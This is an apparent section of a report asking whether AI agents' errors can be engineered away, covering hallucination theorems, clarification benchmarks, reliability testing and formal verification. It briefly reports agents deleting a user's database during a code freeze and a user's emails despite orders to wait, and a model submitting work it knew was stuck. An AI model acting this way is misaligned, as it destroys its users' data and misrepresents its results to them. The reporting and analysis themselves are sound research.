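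The bound depends on further assumptions about how likely unseen statements are to be true. *Innovation* (2026) notes that without one of these assumptions, the bound guarantees nothing once the training text is large enough compared with the number of unseen statements. The theorem also gives no reason to expect a model to hallucinate about facts that appear many times in the training text or that follow from rules, such as sums.

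Calibration is the easiest assumption for developers to give up. Kalai and Vempala warn against concluding that hallucination is inevitable, because training after the prediction stage can make a model less calibrated and more truthful. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it used a database of answers and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else.

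The theorem establishes a limit that comes from missing information and applies to people too. But an agent that needs a stranger's birthday can look it up, ask, or leave the field blank.

### An answer key that no model matches

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, make a much more general argument. They assume that a model is a computable function, meaning that a program can calculate its answer to any question, and that it learns only from examples of questions paired with the right answers. The answer key, which gives the right answer to every question, can be any computable function. They prove that for every such model, there is an answer key on which it makes infinitely many mistakes, however long it is trained.

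The proof uses a technique called diagonalization. It starts with a table that has a row for every model at every stage of its training and a column for every possible question. The "right" answer to the first question can be anything other than the first model's answer, the "right" answer to the second can be anything other than the second model's, and so on down the diagonal. Each model then disagrees with this answer key on at least one question. A small change to the construction makes each model disagree with the key on infinitely many questions.

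The proof works because the answer key depends on the models. It gives no reason to think that the correct answers to people's questions about invoices or software depend on the models in this way. The proof also applies beyond language models. The same table works for any list of computer programs, and for people if a program could in principle reproduce their answers. The proof therefore establishes residual error as a universal limit, which is the least informative of the four claims.

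A model can fail on infinitely many questions and still fail extremely rarely. For example, there are infinitely many questions longer than a billion words, but no user would notice if a model failed only on those. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept that some hallucination is inevitable but argue that this cannot explain the problems people have in practice.

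Xu and colleagues concede two exceptions. A model that declines to answer doesn't hallucinate, and the theorem doesn't apply to a model that gets information from databases or other tools. The second exception may be too generous, since a model and its tools can together form another computable function, and somebody could construct another answer key designed to make it fail. Tools still help with the questions people actually ask.

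Xu and colleagues also conclude that language models should not make safety-critical decisions automatically without outside aids. That may be good advice, but the theorem is a poor reason for it. An aircraft's autopilot also runs a computable function, but engineers judge it by how often it fails.

### Tasks that need more computation

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, base their argument on how much computing a model does. A model performs roughly N²·d operations on an input of N tokens, where d is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. The number of operations therefore depends on the input's length, not its difficulty. One small Llama model performs 109,243,372,873 operations on any 17-token input, whether it is a question about renewable energy or an algebra problem.

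The time-hierarchy theorem, proved in 1965, shows that computers given more time can solve some problems that they can't solve in less. Sikka and Sikka conclude that a language model, or an agent built on one, will "unavoidably hallucinate" on tasks where the computation needed grows with the cube of the task's size or faster. They add that a second agent can't reliably check the first. To confirm that a route through 20 cities is the shortest by comparing it with every other route, an agent would have to examine about 6 × 10¹⁶ routes. Landymore's Futurism article, *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds*, makes a broader claim in its headline than Sikka and Sikka do.

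The premise is roughly right for a single pass through a model, but the conclusion about agents doesn't follow, because a model makes a new pass for every token it writes and can read what it has already written. A model that reasons for 10,000 tokens makes about 10,000 passes. A computer chip also does very little in each step, yet it can carry out very long calculations.

Sikka and Sikka doubt that reasoning models escape the limit, because each pass is still limited and many tasks would need more tokens than developers allow. The first reason would apply equally to the chip, and the second depends on price, which changes over time. They cite Apple research in which reasoning models failed on larger versions of the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. Later that year, Meyerson and colleagues' voting system completed more than a million moves of the puzzle without an error. It used a huge number of separate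 calls to a model, and Sikka and Sikka accept that several models together can do more than one model can.

An agent can also write a short program and run it. To multiply two large matrices, for example, the model only has to write a few lines of code, and an ordinary processor does the arithmetic. If a problem is too large for any computer to solve exactly, as finding the shortest route can be, the agent can report that it has found a good route but hasn't proved it to be the shortest, so computational limits don't force it to overstate its results.

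The theorem also describes how the number of operations grows, so it places little limit on small tasks. Sikka and Sikka take the size of the task, n, to be smaller than N. The cube of n can therefore exceed N²·d only if N is larger than d, which is in the thousands for most current models. In the 17-token example, a cubic task needs at most about 4,100 operations and the model performs 109 billion, so if it gets the answer wrong, the cause is not a lack of computation.

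Some enormous calculations require a minimum amount of computing, whatever method is used. If that minimum is more than anyone has available, then agents, people and ordinary software are all unable to get a guaranteed answer. But the accidents that worry users rarely have this cause. The agent that deleted Jason Lemkin's database during a code freeze, for example, didn't need more computing to avoid deleting it.

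These theorems support the claims that some error will remain, that missing information limits accuracy, and that extreme calculations require a minimum amount of computation. But none of them gives a useful minimum error rate for ordinary work by an agent that can look things up, run programs, reason for longer and decline to answer.

### Why models guess instead of abstaining

Models could avoid many false statements by answering "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that models often guess instead because most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". Under that scoring, any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for expressing uncertainty, and the tenth gave only partial credit.

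They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a stated target t, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A guess with probability p of being right then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. Suppose a model knows the answers to 70 of 100 questions and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others. The table shows its expected score with and without guessing.

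| Confidence target | Penalty for a wrong answer | Score if it guesses | Score if it abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 73 | 70 |
| 50% | 1 | 46 | 70 |
| 75% | 3 | −8 | 70 |
| 90% | 9 | −170 | 70 |

(The paper gives the penalty for a 75% target as 2, but its formula gives 3.)

Kalai and colleagues want to build these targets into the main benchmarks, including coding tests such as SWE-bench. They argue that a few separate hallucination tests can't outweigh the many benchmarks that reward guessing. Giving models a search engine doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because when the search finds nothing, a guess still scores better than abstaining.

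Kalai and colleagues show that models have an incentive to guess, but not how much hallucination it causes. They didn't train a model under the new grading to see whether it would guess less. If they are right, much of the remaining hallucination isn't inherent to language models, and developers could reduce it by changing how they score them.

Abstaining at the right moments also requires a model to recognize when it is likely to be wrong. Models appear to have some of the information they need to do this. Kalai and Vempala cite several studies in which researchers detected hallucinations from a model's internal workings, its token probabilities or its answers to further questions. But later training can weaken the link between a model's confidence and its accuracy. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after it was trained to predict text, but less so after reinforcement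 learning.

Recent evidence on abstention is mixed. Some Claude models abstained too often in Chroma's 2025 tests, and the newer agents in Rabanser and colleagues' study were no better than older ones at recognizing their failures on open-ended tasks. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) reports that AI tools may be hallucinating less but still give wrong answers in polished, confident language. The article doesn't measure how often the tools abstain, but it warns that people check answers less as the tools become more accurate.

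Abstaining also interrupts an agent's work, which a quiz doesn't measure. An agent that is unsure at 2% of the steps in a 500-step job, and stops each time, would stop about ten times. It might make far fewer mistakes, but its user would have to answer about ten questions or leave parts of the job undone.

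## Can ambiguity in instructions be engineered away?

An AI agent may be unsure of a fact about the world, or of what its user wants. It can look up a stranger's birthday, but a web search won't reveal which of two reports its user had in mind. People have always left things out of their instructions, and those who work for them have had to guess or ask. AI agents often do this badly, and training can improve that, but some gaps in the instructions would remain however capable the agent became.

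### Why no instruction covers every case

Suppose the right way to do a job depends on 30 yes-or-no facts, such as whether a customer has already paid. These facts can combine in more than a billion ways (2³⁰), too many for anyone to write an instruction for each. A general rule covers many cases, but it either requires judgement or gives the wrong result in some of them. "Delete the unimportant emails" leaves the agent to decide what is unimportant. "Delete all emails more than a year old" requires no judgement, but following it may delete a lease that the user still needs. An instruction can specify what to do in every case, as "delete nothing" does, but in open-ended work it will sometimes specify something the user doesn't want.

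This argument applies to open-ended work and is not a proof. People can specify a narrow task completely, as τ-bench's designers did, but doing so takes far more testing than most users would do before sending a request. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) notes that linguists regard underspecification as a common feature of human language.

Economists reached a similar conclusion about contracts. Two companies can't foresee every event that might affect a ten-year deal, and describing even the foreseeable ones takes time and legal fees. In 1986 Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued that ownership matters because the owner of an asset decides how to use it in situations the contract doesn't cover. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole later objected that people who can't describe future events may still be able to foresee what they stand to gain or lose, and can agree to fill in the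 details when the time comes. An AI agent can fill in the details later by asking its user when it reaches a case the instructions don't cover.

### An order with two readings

A commander orders an officer to hold a bridge, but the approaching enemy force is too strong to stop. If the commander wants to use the bridge later, the officer should leave it standing and delay the enemy for as long as possible. If the commander only wants to keep the enemy from crossing, the officer should blow it up. A more intelligent officer could better judge how long the defence would last, but still wouldn't know what the commander wants. If everything the officer knows makes it 60% likely that the commander wants to use the bridge later, the best guess has a 40% chance of being wrong, and further reasoning from the same evidence can't reduce that.

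Armies reduce this problem through mission command, which grew out of Prussian practice in the nineteenth century. The commander states the purpose of an order and leaves subordinates to choose the means. An officer ordered to "hold the bridge so that the division can cross on Thursday" knows not to blow it up. The officer can also work out whether to strip the bridge for building materials, even if the commander never considered the question. Mission command depends on shared training and sound judgement, and it can go wrong. At Spicheren in 1870, a Prussian division commander attacked on his own initiative and started a battle that the high command had not planned.

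The gaps in an instruction fall into three groups:

- **Inferable:** Context that the agent has or can look up would settle the matter. An officer who has read the plan for Thursday knows to keep the bridge.
- **Answerable:** Only the principal knows what is wanted, and a question would settle it.
- **Undecided:** The principal hasn't made the choice, and may not have realized that there is one.

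Better inference fills only the inferable gaps in an instruction. For answerable and undecided gaps, it can help an agent notice that something is missing and ask a good question, but it can't supply the answer.

### How well models guess

In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how often models meet unstated requirements. They chose 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each main prompt stated ten of the task's requirements and left out the other ten. In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time.

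The models did best on unstated requirements about format, such as putting a summary first, and guessed 70.7% of them. They did worst on requirements that apply only in certain circumstances, such as warning a traveller about the weather, and guessed 22.9% of those. The reasoning model o3-mini guessed about a fifth more of the unstated requirements than Llama 3.3, so more capable models probably fill in more of the requirements that can be inferred.

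A model's correct guess about an unstated requirement may not last, however. When Yang and colleagues replaced one version of a model with the next, compliance fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of the unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. One update to GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to write text that was easy to skim. A company that relies on a model's guesses could see its agent behave differently after an upgrade, even though nobody changed the instructions. Stating every requirement didn't fully solve the problem either, because these models followed each one less often as the list grew.

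### Do agents notice what is missing?

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 500 real software problems under three conditions. Some agents got the full description, some got a summary without the important details, and some got the summary and had to question a simulated user who knew the rest. Questioning the user raised success rates by up to 74% over the summary alone. Claude Sonnet 4 recovered 89% of the success rate it had with full information, while Llama 3.1 recovered 54% of its own.

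In that comparison, the prompt told the agents that the user had details they hadn't been given. A second experiment gave agents either the full description or the summary and let them decide whether to ask questions. Sonnet 4 made the right choice 74% of the time when the prompt mildly reminded it that it could ask, and 89% when the prompt stressed that its success depended on asking. Llama 3.1 asked almost every time under the stronger prompt, even when nothing was missing. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, although it is about as good as Sonnet 4 at solving fully described problems, so skill at a task doesn't ensure that an agent will ask for missing details.

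Some models that fail to ask for clarification can still recognize ambiguity when asked about it. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested ten older models on questions such as "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each film version. When asked whether such questions were ambiguous, most of the models said yes more often than not, and many did so 60–80% of the time. When given the questions without being asked about ambiguity, even the models that asked for clarification most often did so only about 5% of the time. The true gap is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because many of the models also called clear questions ambiguous.

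*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test of whether agents notice gaps that appear only once the work is under way. The benchmark removes, blurs or contradicts several pieces of information in each of 300 programming and database tasks. Agents can question a simulated colleague, who answers only if a question addresses one of these gaps. With all the information, leading models of early 2026 solved 75–89% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts. When they had to decide for themselves what to ask, they solved 4–24%. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes noted in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway.

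Newer models do much better. These scores come from the current leaderboard in Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 57% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 77% |
| Muse Wonder | 80% |

The best scores are now in the range that the earlier models reached with full information. The testing may have changed, though, since Scale Labs' older commentary lists Opus 4.6 at only 24%. The scores also appear to count a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeds. If so, Muse Wonder's success rate on a single attempt could be anywhere from 41% to 80%, depending on how much its results vary between attempts. Every gap in the benchmark has exactly one right answer, which the simulated colleague knows, so the progress is on gaps that someone can fill, not on ones where nobody has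 decided the answer.

In research tasks, an agent's wrong guess about what the user wants can be hard to detect. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed details such as the time period or the exact technical term from questions for three research agents, one of them based on GPT-5.4. The reports met the original need less well, but their sources supported them about as well as before, so checking the citations would not reveal that a report had answered a different question. The agents usually showed no sign of noticing the missing details, and when they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and carried on.

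### What a question costs

Asking takes the principal's time, so an agent shouldn't ask about everything. *LHAW* (2026) proposes that agents ask only when the information is worth more than the interruption costs. Suppose an agent's best guess is right with probability p, a wrong guess costs the principal L minutes, and a question costs c minutes. If the answer would settle the matter, asking is worthwhile when

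(1 − p) × L > c

If an agent's guess is 90% likely to be right and a mistake would waste an hour, guessing wastes six minutes on average, so a two-minute question is worth asking. At 99%, guessing wastes 36 seconds on average, and the agent should go ahead. But if the mistake would destroy a database that took 1,000 hours to build, even a 1% chance of error means losing ten hours of work on average. An agent that guesses better can therefore ask fewer questions about ordinary work but should still ask before most irreversible steps.

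Questions add up when one person supervises many agents. HiL-Bench's tasks have an average of 3.8 gaps each. Someone with ten agents that each finished one such task an hour would get 38 questions an hour, or one every 95 seconds. Real tasks probably have fewer gaps, since HiL-Bench adds them on purpose. Agents also differ in how many questions they need. In Ambig-SWE, Qwen 3 Coder asked about six per task when the prompt forced it to ask. Sonnet 4 learned nearly as much from four, because it explored the code first and asked only about what it couldn't find there.

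The timing of clarification also matters. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave agents the missing information at different points in a run, whether or not they had asked for it. For one of their benchmarks, the table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded when the instruction left out either the goal (what to produce) or an input (such as which data to use).

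| When the information arrived | Missing goal | Missing input |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% |
| After 10% of the run | 78% | 46% |
| After 30% | 50% | 36% |
| After 50% | 44% | 36% |
| After 70% | 39% | 32% |
| After 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

An agent that learns its goal late has already built the wrong thing. Late information can still help, though. In code repair, learning about a missing rule 90% of the way through raised success from 56% to 68%. The runs lasted only 6 to 20 actions, so "after 10%" means at the first or second action, and some of the task groups were small.

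In a separate test with vague office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked for clarification in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 did ask, their first question came on average 43% and 50% of the way through, respectively. Asking earlier isn't always possible, because an agent may have to start work to find out what is missing. When Trinh and colleagues let Opus 4.6 see only the description of a database task, it asked about 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it could explore the database. An agent can sensibly compromise by reading and testing first, then asking before it changes anything.

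Agents already ask for clarification fairly often in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about 500,000 Claude Code sessions and found that Claude stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This suggests that Claude has some awareness of its own uncertainty, but the data can't show whether it asked the right questions at the right moments.

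### When the principal hasn't decided

Asking the principal a clarifying question helps only if they know the answer. Wen and colleagues point out that people often turn to a research agent before they know exactly what they need. They collected 203 cases in which three junior researchers rewrote a request after reading an agent's answer, and 176 of the rewrites contained information missing from the original. Some of the researchers may have forgotten to include it, but others may have discovered what they wanted only by seeing an answer that didn't provide it.

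*Don't Guess, Just Ask* (Chen, Zhong et al., 2026) studied 341 software projects that each began with a vague wish. A language model played the user, with one of three personalities based on real conversations between developers and coding agents. Questions to the user consistently improved the written requirements, and they also improved the software. Conversations with expert users were short and productive, while those with vague users went on for many rounds and yielded little. New information often appeared in later rounds because the users changed their requirements. Simulated users are weak evidence of how often people change their minds, but in Anthropic's data, 5% of real users' interruptions were to change the requirements partway through a task.

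More questions may not help a person who has no preference yet, but examples might. Claude Code's most common reason for stopping, at 35% of stops, was to offer a choice between approaches. Agents also work cheaply enough to produce two drafts and let the principal pick one. That suits a web page, but not a decision that rules out the alternative, such as an officer's decision to blow up a bridge. The principal can also hand over the decision in advance, as a commander does under mission command. An agent allowed to choose the colour of a web page makes no mistake by choosing blue. But the principal has to accept someone else's choices, and may hesitate to do so when the stakes are high.

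### How much better agents could fix

Human organizations face the same limits and still get their work done. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found that people in its dialogues rarely asked about ambiguous wording and usually acted on an assumption, while language models sometimes did ask. Assumptions work well among people who know each other and can easily correct mistakes. An assistant who has worked for someone for twenty years needs less explanation than a new one, and an agent with access to its principal's past messages and decisions could learn the same habits much faster. If that knowledge raised the chance of a correct guess about the bridge from 60% to 95%, the error rate would fall from 40% to 5%. Agents could become able to infer much of what they have to ask today.

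The tendency to guess also looks more like a product of training than a limit of the technology. Su and Cardie suggest that training rewards direct answers and so teaches models to hide their doubts, though they didn't test this by training a model differently. Others have trained models to ask. Li, Wu and Meng found in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) that prompting alone led models to ask about everything or to ask questions too vague to help, and they developed rewards that teach a model when and how to ask. The agent trained in *CLEAT* (2026) asked about 85.6% of vague instructions and judged correctly whether to ask 84% of the time. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a mid-sized model for useful questions and penalized irrelevant ones. Training it on database tasks also improved its questions in programming tasks, and vice versa, so the model had learned more than a list of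 details that instructions typically leave out.

Failing to notice a gap in the instructions, guessing silently and asking too late are therefore engineering problems, and the leaderboard shows how quickly developers can reduce them. Ambiguity also explains less of agents' worst behaviour than one might expect. Jason Lemkin and Summer Yue had both told their agents to wait for approval, and a clearer instruction might not have saved Lemkin's database or Yue's emails.

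Any agent that acts for someone else, however intelligent, would still face gaps in its instructions that only the principal can fill. It can't deduce what the principal learned this morning and has told nobody, or a decision that the principal hasn't made. It might predict the decision correctly, but a prediction doesn't give it permission to act. How much this matters depends mainly on how quickly the principal can reply. If a reply takes less than a minute, the work is only briefly interrupted. If the principal is asleep or out of contact, the agent must wait, risk a wrong guess or rely on whatever discretion it already has, as a human subordinate would.

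## What does each further step in reliability cost?

Some people expect agents' failures to disappear soon, and others consider them permanent. A middle position is that nothing prevents agents from becoming reliable, but each tenfold cut in their failure rate takes about as much work as the last. Engineers count these cuts in nines, so a 90% success rate is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. If the middle position is right, an agent that works 90% of the time still has most of its development ahead of it.

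### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving cars for five years, called improving reliability a "march of nines" in an October 2025 podcast interview (Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*). He said a demo that works 90% of the time has only reached the first nine, and that "every single nine is the same amount of work". His team got through two or three nines in those five years. At that pace, the four further nines from 90% to 99.999% would take about seven to ten years.

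METR's curve also implies a march of nines, but a much faster one, in which each nine takes about 15 months at the November 2026 pace. Each nine may still cost more than the last, because developers have spent more on each generation of models.

Patel asked whether self-driving cars are a fair comparison. Cars had to be extremely safe before anyone could sell them, since a human driver makes a mistake only about once every 400,000 miles, or seven years. But a coding agent works so fast that it would get through seven years of work much sooner. Karpathy thinks software may be even harder, because it involves many more kinds of situations than driving. Patel also suggested that much of the time spent on self-driving went into basic perception and common sense, and that language models already have both. Karpathy doubted that they have enough of either, but agreed that software is far easier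 to change and copy than anything physical.

Whether another nine is worth its cost depends on how many jobs agents do and how much damage a failure causes. Suppose each nine costs a developer $10 million, agents do ten million jobs a year, and a failure costs $100. Going from 90% to 99% saves $90 million a year, but going from 99% to 99.9% saves only $9 million. If a failure costs $10,000, each nine pays for itself within a year up to 99.99%. Ten times as many jobs would pay for one more nine, because the developer pays for an improvement once and every copy of the model benefits. So if cost sets a floor on the failure rate, that floor should fall as people use agents more.

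### What it takes to show that an agent is reliable

A developer also has to show that an agent has reached a given success rate. If an agent fails at a rate p, its chance of completing n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

So after n trials without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

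| Success rate to show | Trials without a failure | Checking time at ten minutes per trial |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 300 | 50 hours |
| 99.9% | 3,000 | 500 hours |
| 99.99% | 30,000 | 5,000 hours |
| 99.999% | 300,000 | 50,000 hours |

An agent has to be more reliable than the target to have a good chance of passing such a test. One that succeeds 99.9% of the time has only a 5% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure, while one that succeeds 99.99% of the time has a 74% chance. If the developer allows one failure, the test needs about 4,700 trials.

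These numbers help explain why METR publishes no 99% horizon. An agent that solved all 228 of METR's tasks would show only that its success rate was above about 98.7%, and that rate would be an average over tasks of very different lengths. Running the same tasks again adds less evidence than the formula suggests, because agents tend to solve or fail the same ones each time. The trials must also resemble the agent's real work, and each new model needs a new set of trials. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, scored less than half as much as Opus 4.6 on one retrieval test, so a developer who had tested Opus 4.6 thoroughly could not have assumed that Opus 4.7 would do as well.

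Testing alone can't show that the most dangerous systems are reliable enough. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system whose chance of failing during a ten-hour mission must be no more than one in a billion. A single copy that just met this standard would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take 114 years on average. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, also concludes that scientific evidence can support only relatively modest claims of reliability.

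Butler and Finelli also examined whether developers could do better by fixing each fault as it appeared and projecting the improvement forward. In one program, each fix cut the failure rate to roughly a quarter of what it had been. If that pattern continued, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the standard, and finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years.

Their calculation shows a weakness in the idea that each nine of reliability takes the same work. The number of fixes per nine was constant, at fewer than two, but each fault took about four times as long to find as the one before. An agent that fails once in ten runs gives its developers 100 failures in 1,000 runs, while one that fails once in 1,000 runs needs 100,000 runs to produce as many. If developers learn mainly from failures, the work per nine can stay the same only if the number of runs grows tenfold with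 each nine and people or software can pick out the failures with little effort.

### Aviation and self-driving cars

Commercial aviation shows how far such improvement can go. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT estimated that airline passengers worldwide had about a one in 350,000 chance of dying per flight boarded in 1968–1977, and a one in 13.7 million chance in 2018–2022. The risk fell 39-fold in about half a century, or roughly tenfold every 30 years.

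Much of the improvement came from studying accidents. Investigators publish the causes of crashes, and regulators can then require changes across whole fleets. After crews repeatedly flew working aircraft into hillsides, regulators required alarms that warn of approaching ground. Aircraft also have duplicate engines, controls and pilots, so one failure seldom causes a crash. Airlines limit what crews have to deal with by flying between prepared airports under air traffic control and grounding aircraft in dangerous weather.

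Self-driving cars took longer than their developers had promised. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin predicted that ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Waymo (2023) reported two collisions serious enough for a police report in its first million miles without a human driver. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven more than 270 million such miles in five American metropolitan areas. It calculates that its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths.

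The 82% reduction amounts to 841 fewer injury crashes, so Waymo's cars must have had about 185. That is one every 1.5 million miles, compared with one every 260,000 miles for human drivers. These counts include crashes that other drivers caused, which better software can only partly prevent.

The trend is less clear than the totals. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* cites a peer-reviewed study of Waymo's first 56 million miles that found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries. At 170 million miles, Waymo put the reduction in crashes with serious or fatal injuries at 92%. If that figure is comparable to the 95% at 270 million miles, Waymo's cars had almost no such crashes in the 100 million miles between. Changes in the cities covered or the human benchmark may explain part of this improvement, and so may chance, because serious crashes are rare. The reduction in all injury crashes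 was 82% at both 170 million and 270 million miles.

Waymo's experience also shows how long it can take to prove that a system is safe. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, a research organization, calculated that self-driving cars would need to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they killed no more often than human drivers. That figure comes from applying the 3/n rule to the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Waymo reached about that distance only in mid-2026. By then its cars had been in fatal crashes, although other drivers caused the best-known ones.

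Waymo improved its cars by studying incidents, adding overlapping sensors and limiting where the cars drive. It also has staff who can help a car remotely. In Patel's interview, Karpathy said he suspected that people were more involved than passengers realize, but that he didn't know the details of Waymo's system.

### What agents have in common with aircraft and cars

Developers of AI agents can study far more failures than aircraft developers can, with a complete record of every command, and can then distribute an improved model to all its users at once. But they learn only from the failures that somebody notices. When GPT-6 Astra misread its own experiment at Epoch AI, the log would have looked like that of a successful run. A fix may also not last as an aircraft alarm does, because training a model to do one thing better can make it worse at another.

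Redundancy helps agents less than it helps aircraft, because copies of one model often fail for the same reason and two engines usually don't.

A general-purpose agent also has no fixed operating domain, but the company using it can create one by limiting the agent's tools and jobs. OpenAI's agents already do much better at monitoring training runs than at research jobs in general. The histories of aviation and self-driving cars therefore support the forecast of steady improvement mainly for agents in narrow roles where failures are easy to see. An agent that takes on any job for any user is closer to what Karpathy had in mind, and it meets new situations faster than its developers can study them.

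### Accidents without a faulty part

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that better parts can't prevent every accident in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity lets small failures combine in ways nobody foresaw, and tight coupling means that one event quickly leads to the next, leaving little time to intervene. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open while a light on the control panel suggested that it had closed. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water. Each problem was manageable alone, but together they caused part of the reactor's core to melt.

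Perrow considers such accidents inevitable in these systems and warns that extra safety devices can add complexity. The number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of parts. A system with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs that might interact, while one with 1,000 parts has 499,500.

Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, replied by studying organizations that run dangerous systems with very few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They found that these organizations train constantly, encourage people to report their own mistakes and let those closest to a problem make urgent decisions. On a carrier, even a junior sailor can stop a landing. How a system is run can therefore make up for some of the danger in its design, though at considerable expense.

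The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons, and found more support for Perrow. In one 1962 incident, a guard in Minnesota shot at a bear climbing a fence and set off a sabotage alarm. Faulty wiring at an airfield in Wisconsin turned the alarm into an order for nuclear-armed aircraft to take off. People stopped the aircraft in time, but the danger had come from a safety system.

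Neither side's evidence establishes a minimum accident rate. Perrow accepts that the accidents he calls inevitable are rare. He counted aircraft among the complex and tightly coupled systems, yet flying has become far safer since 1984. Calling such accidents inevitable therefore means only that some error will remain, unless someone can also show that they must happen often.

Perrow's theory is more useful as a guide to where agent developers should focus their effort. If Summer Yue's explanation of her lost emails is right, her agent resembled one of Perrow's systems, because a routine summary had an effect she hadn't foreseen and the deletions followed too quickly for her to prevent them. A more accurate model might have prevented the loss, but so would looser coupling, such as moving emails to a folder for 30 days before deleting them. This kind of delay has few drawbacks in software,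 but it may be impossible in a nuclear reactor or a fast-moving market.

### Cheaper trials and formal proof

Developers can test agents faster than engineers can test aircraft. Butler and Finelli make an exception to their argument for systems that act rarely but are quick to test. If a system gets one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, showing that it meets the one-in-a-billion rate takes about 1.3 years of testing instead of a million years. Many agent jobs are somewhat like this, since a harness can run thousands of copies of a simulated job at once.

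The cost then depends mainly on checking the results. At $1 a run, the 300,000 trials needed to show 99.999% reliability would cost $300,000, but a person who spent ten minutes checking each result would need about 25 years of full-time work. A program can do the checking almost for free, as long as it tests for what the user wants. Such tests can easily miss something the user needs. METR found that code could pass its tests and still not be ready to use.

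For some software, a mathematical proof can replace trials. In formal verification, someone writes a specification of what a program must do and proves that the program meets it for every possible input. A small program called a proof checker then checks each step. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that when a model writes the proof, its hallucinations do no harm, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again.

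Until recently the cost of expert labour kept this method rare. Proving the core of one operating system, seL4, correct took about 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proofs are 180 million lines long, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

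The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether it crashes. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic turned 239 of these tests into statements about the compiled programs, and Claude then proved that none of the programs would crash, misuse memory or fail an internal check on any input under 64 megabytes. The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never cover them all. Within its assumptions, the proof reduces the rate of these failures to zero in a single step, rather than tenfold at a time.

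The proofs depend on the assumptions that each program runs one operation at a time and that the RISC-V chip and Linux behave as modelled. They don't rule out other kinds of bug, so a calculator that never crashes could still give wrong answers. Claude had to patch some of the programs before it could prove them safe, and it couldn't prove others safe.

More ambitious specifications are possible. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's agents proved central security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. The proofs run to about 6.5 million lines, but they rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor descriptions, which people have to trust, so reviewers can concentrate on those.

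Errors in that shorter text can still make a proof worthless. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a verification company, argue that the hard part is now choosing the right specification, model and assumptions. Keles (2026) is optimistic about formal verification but warns in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that verified systems can still have bugs.

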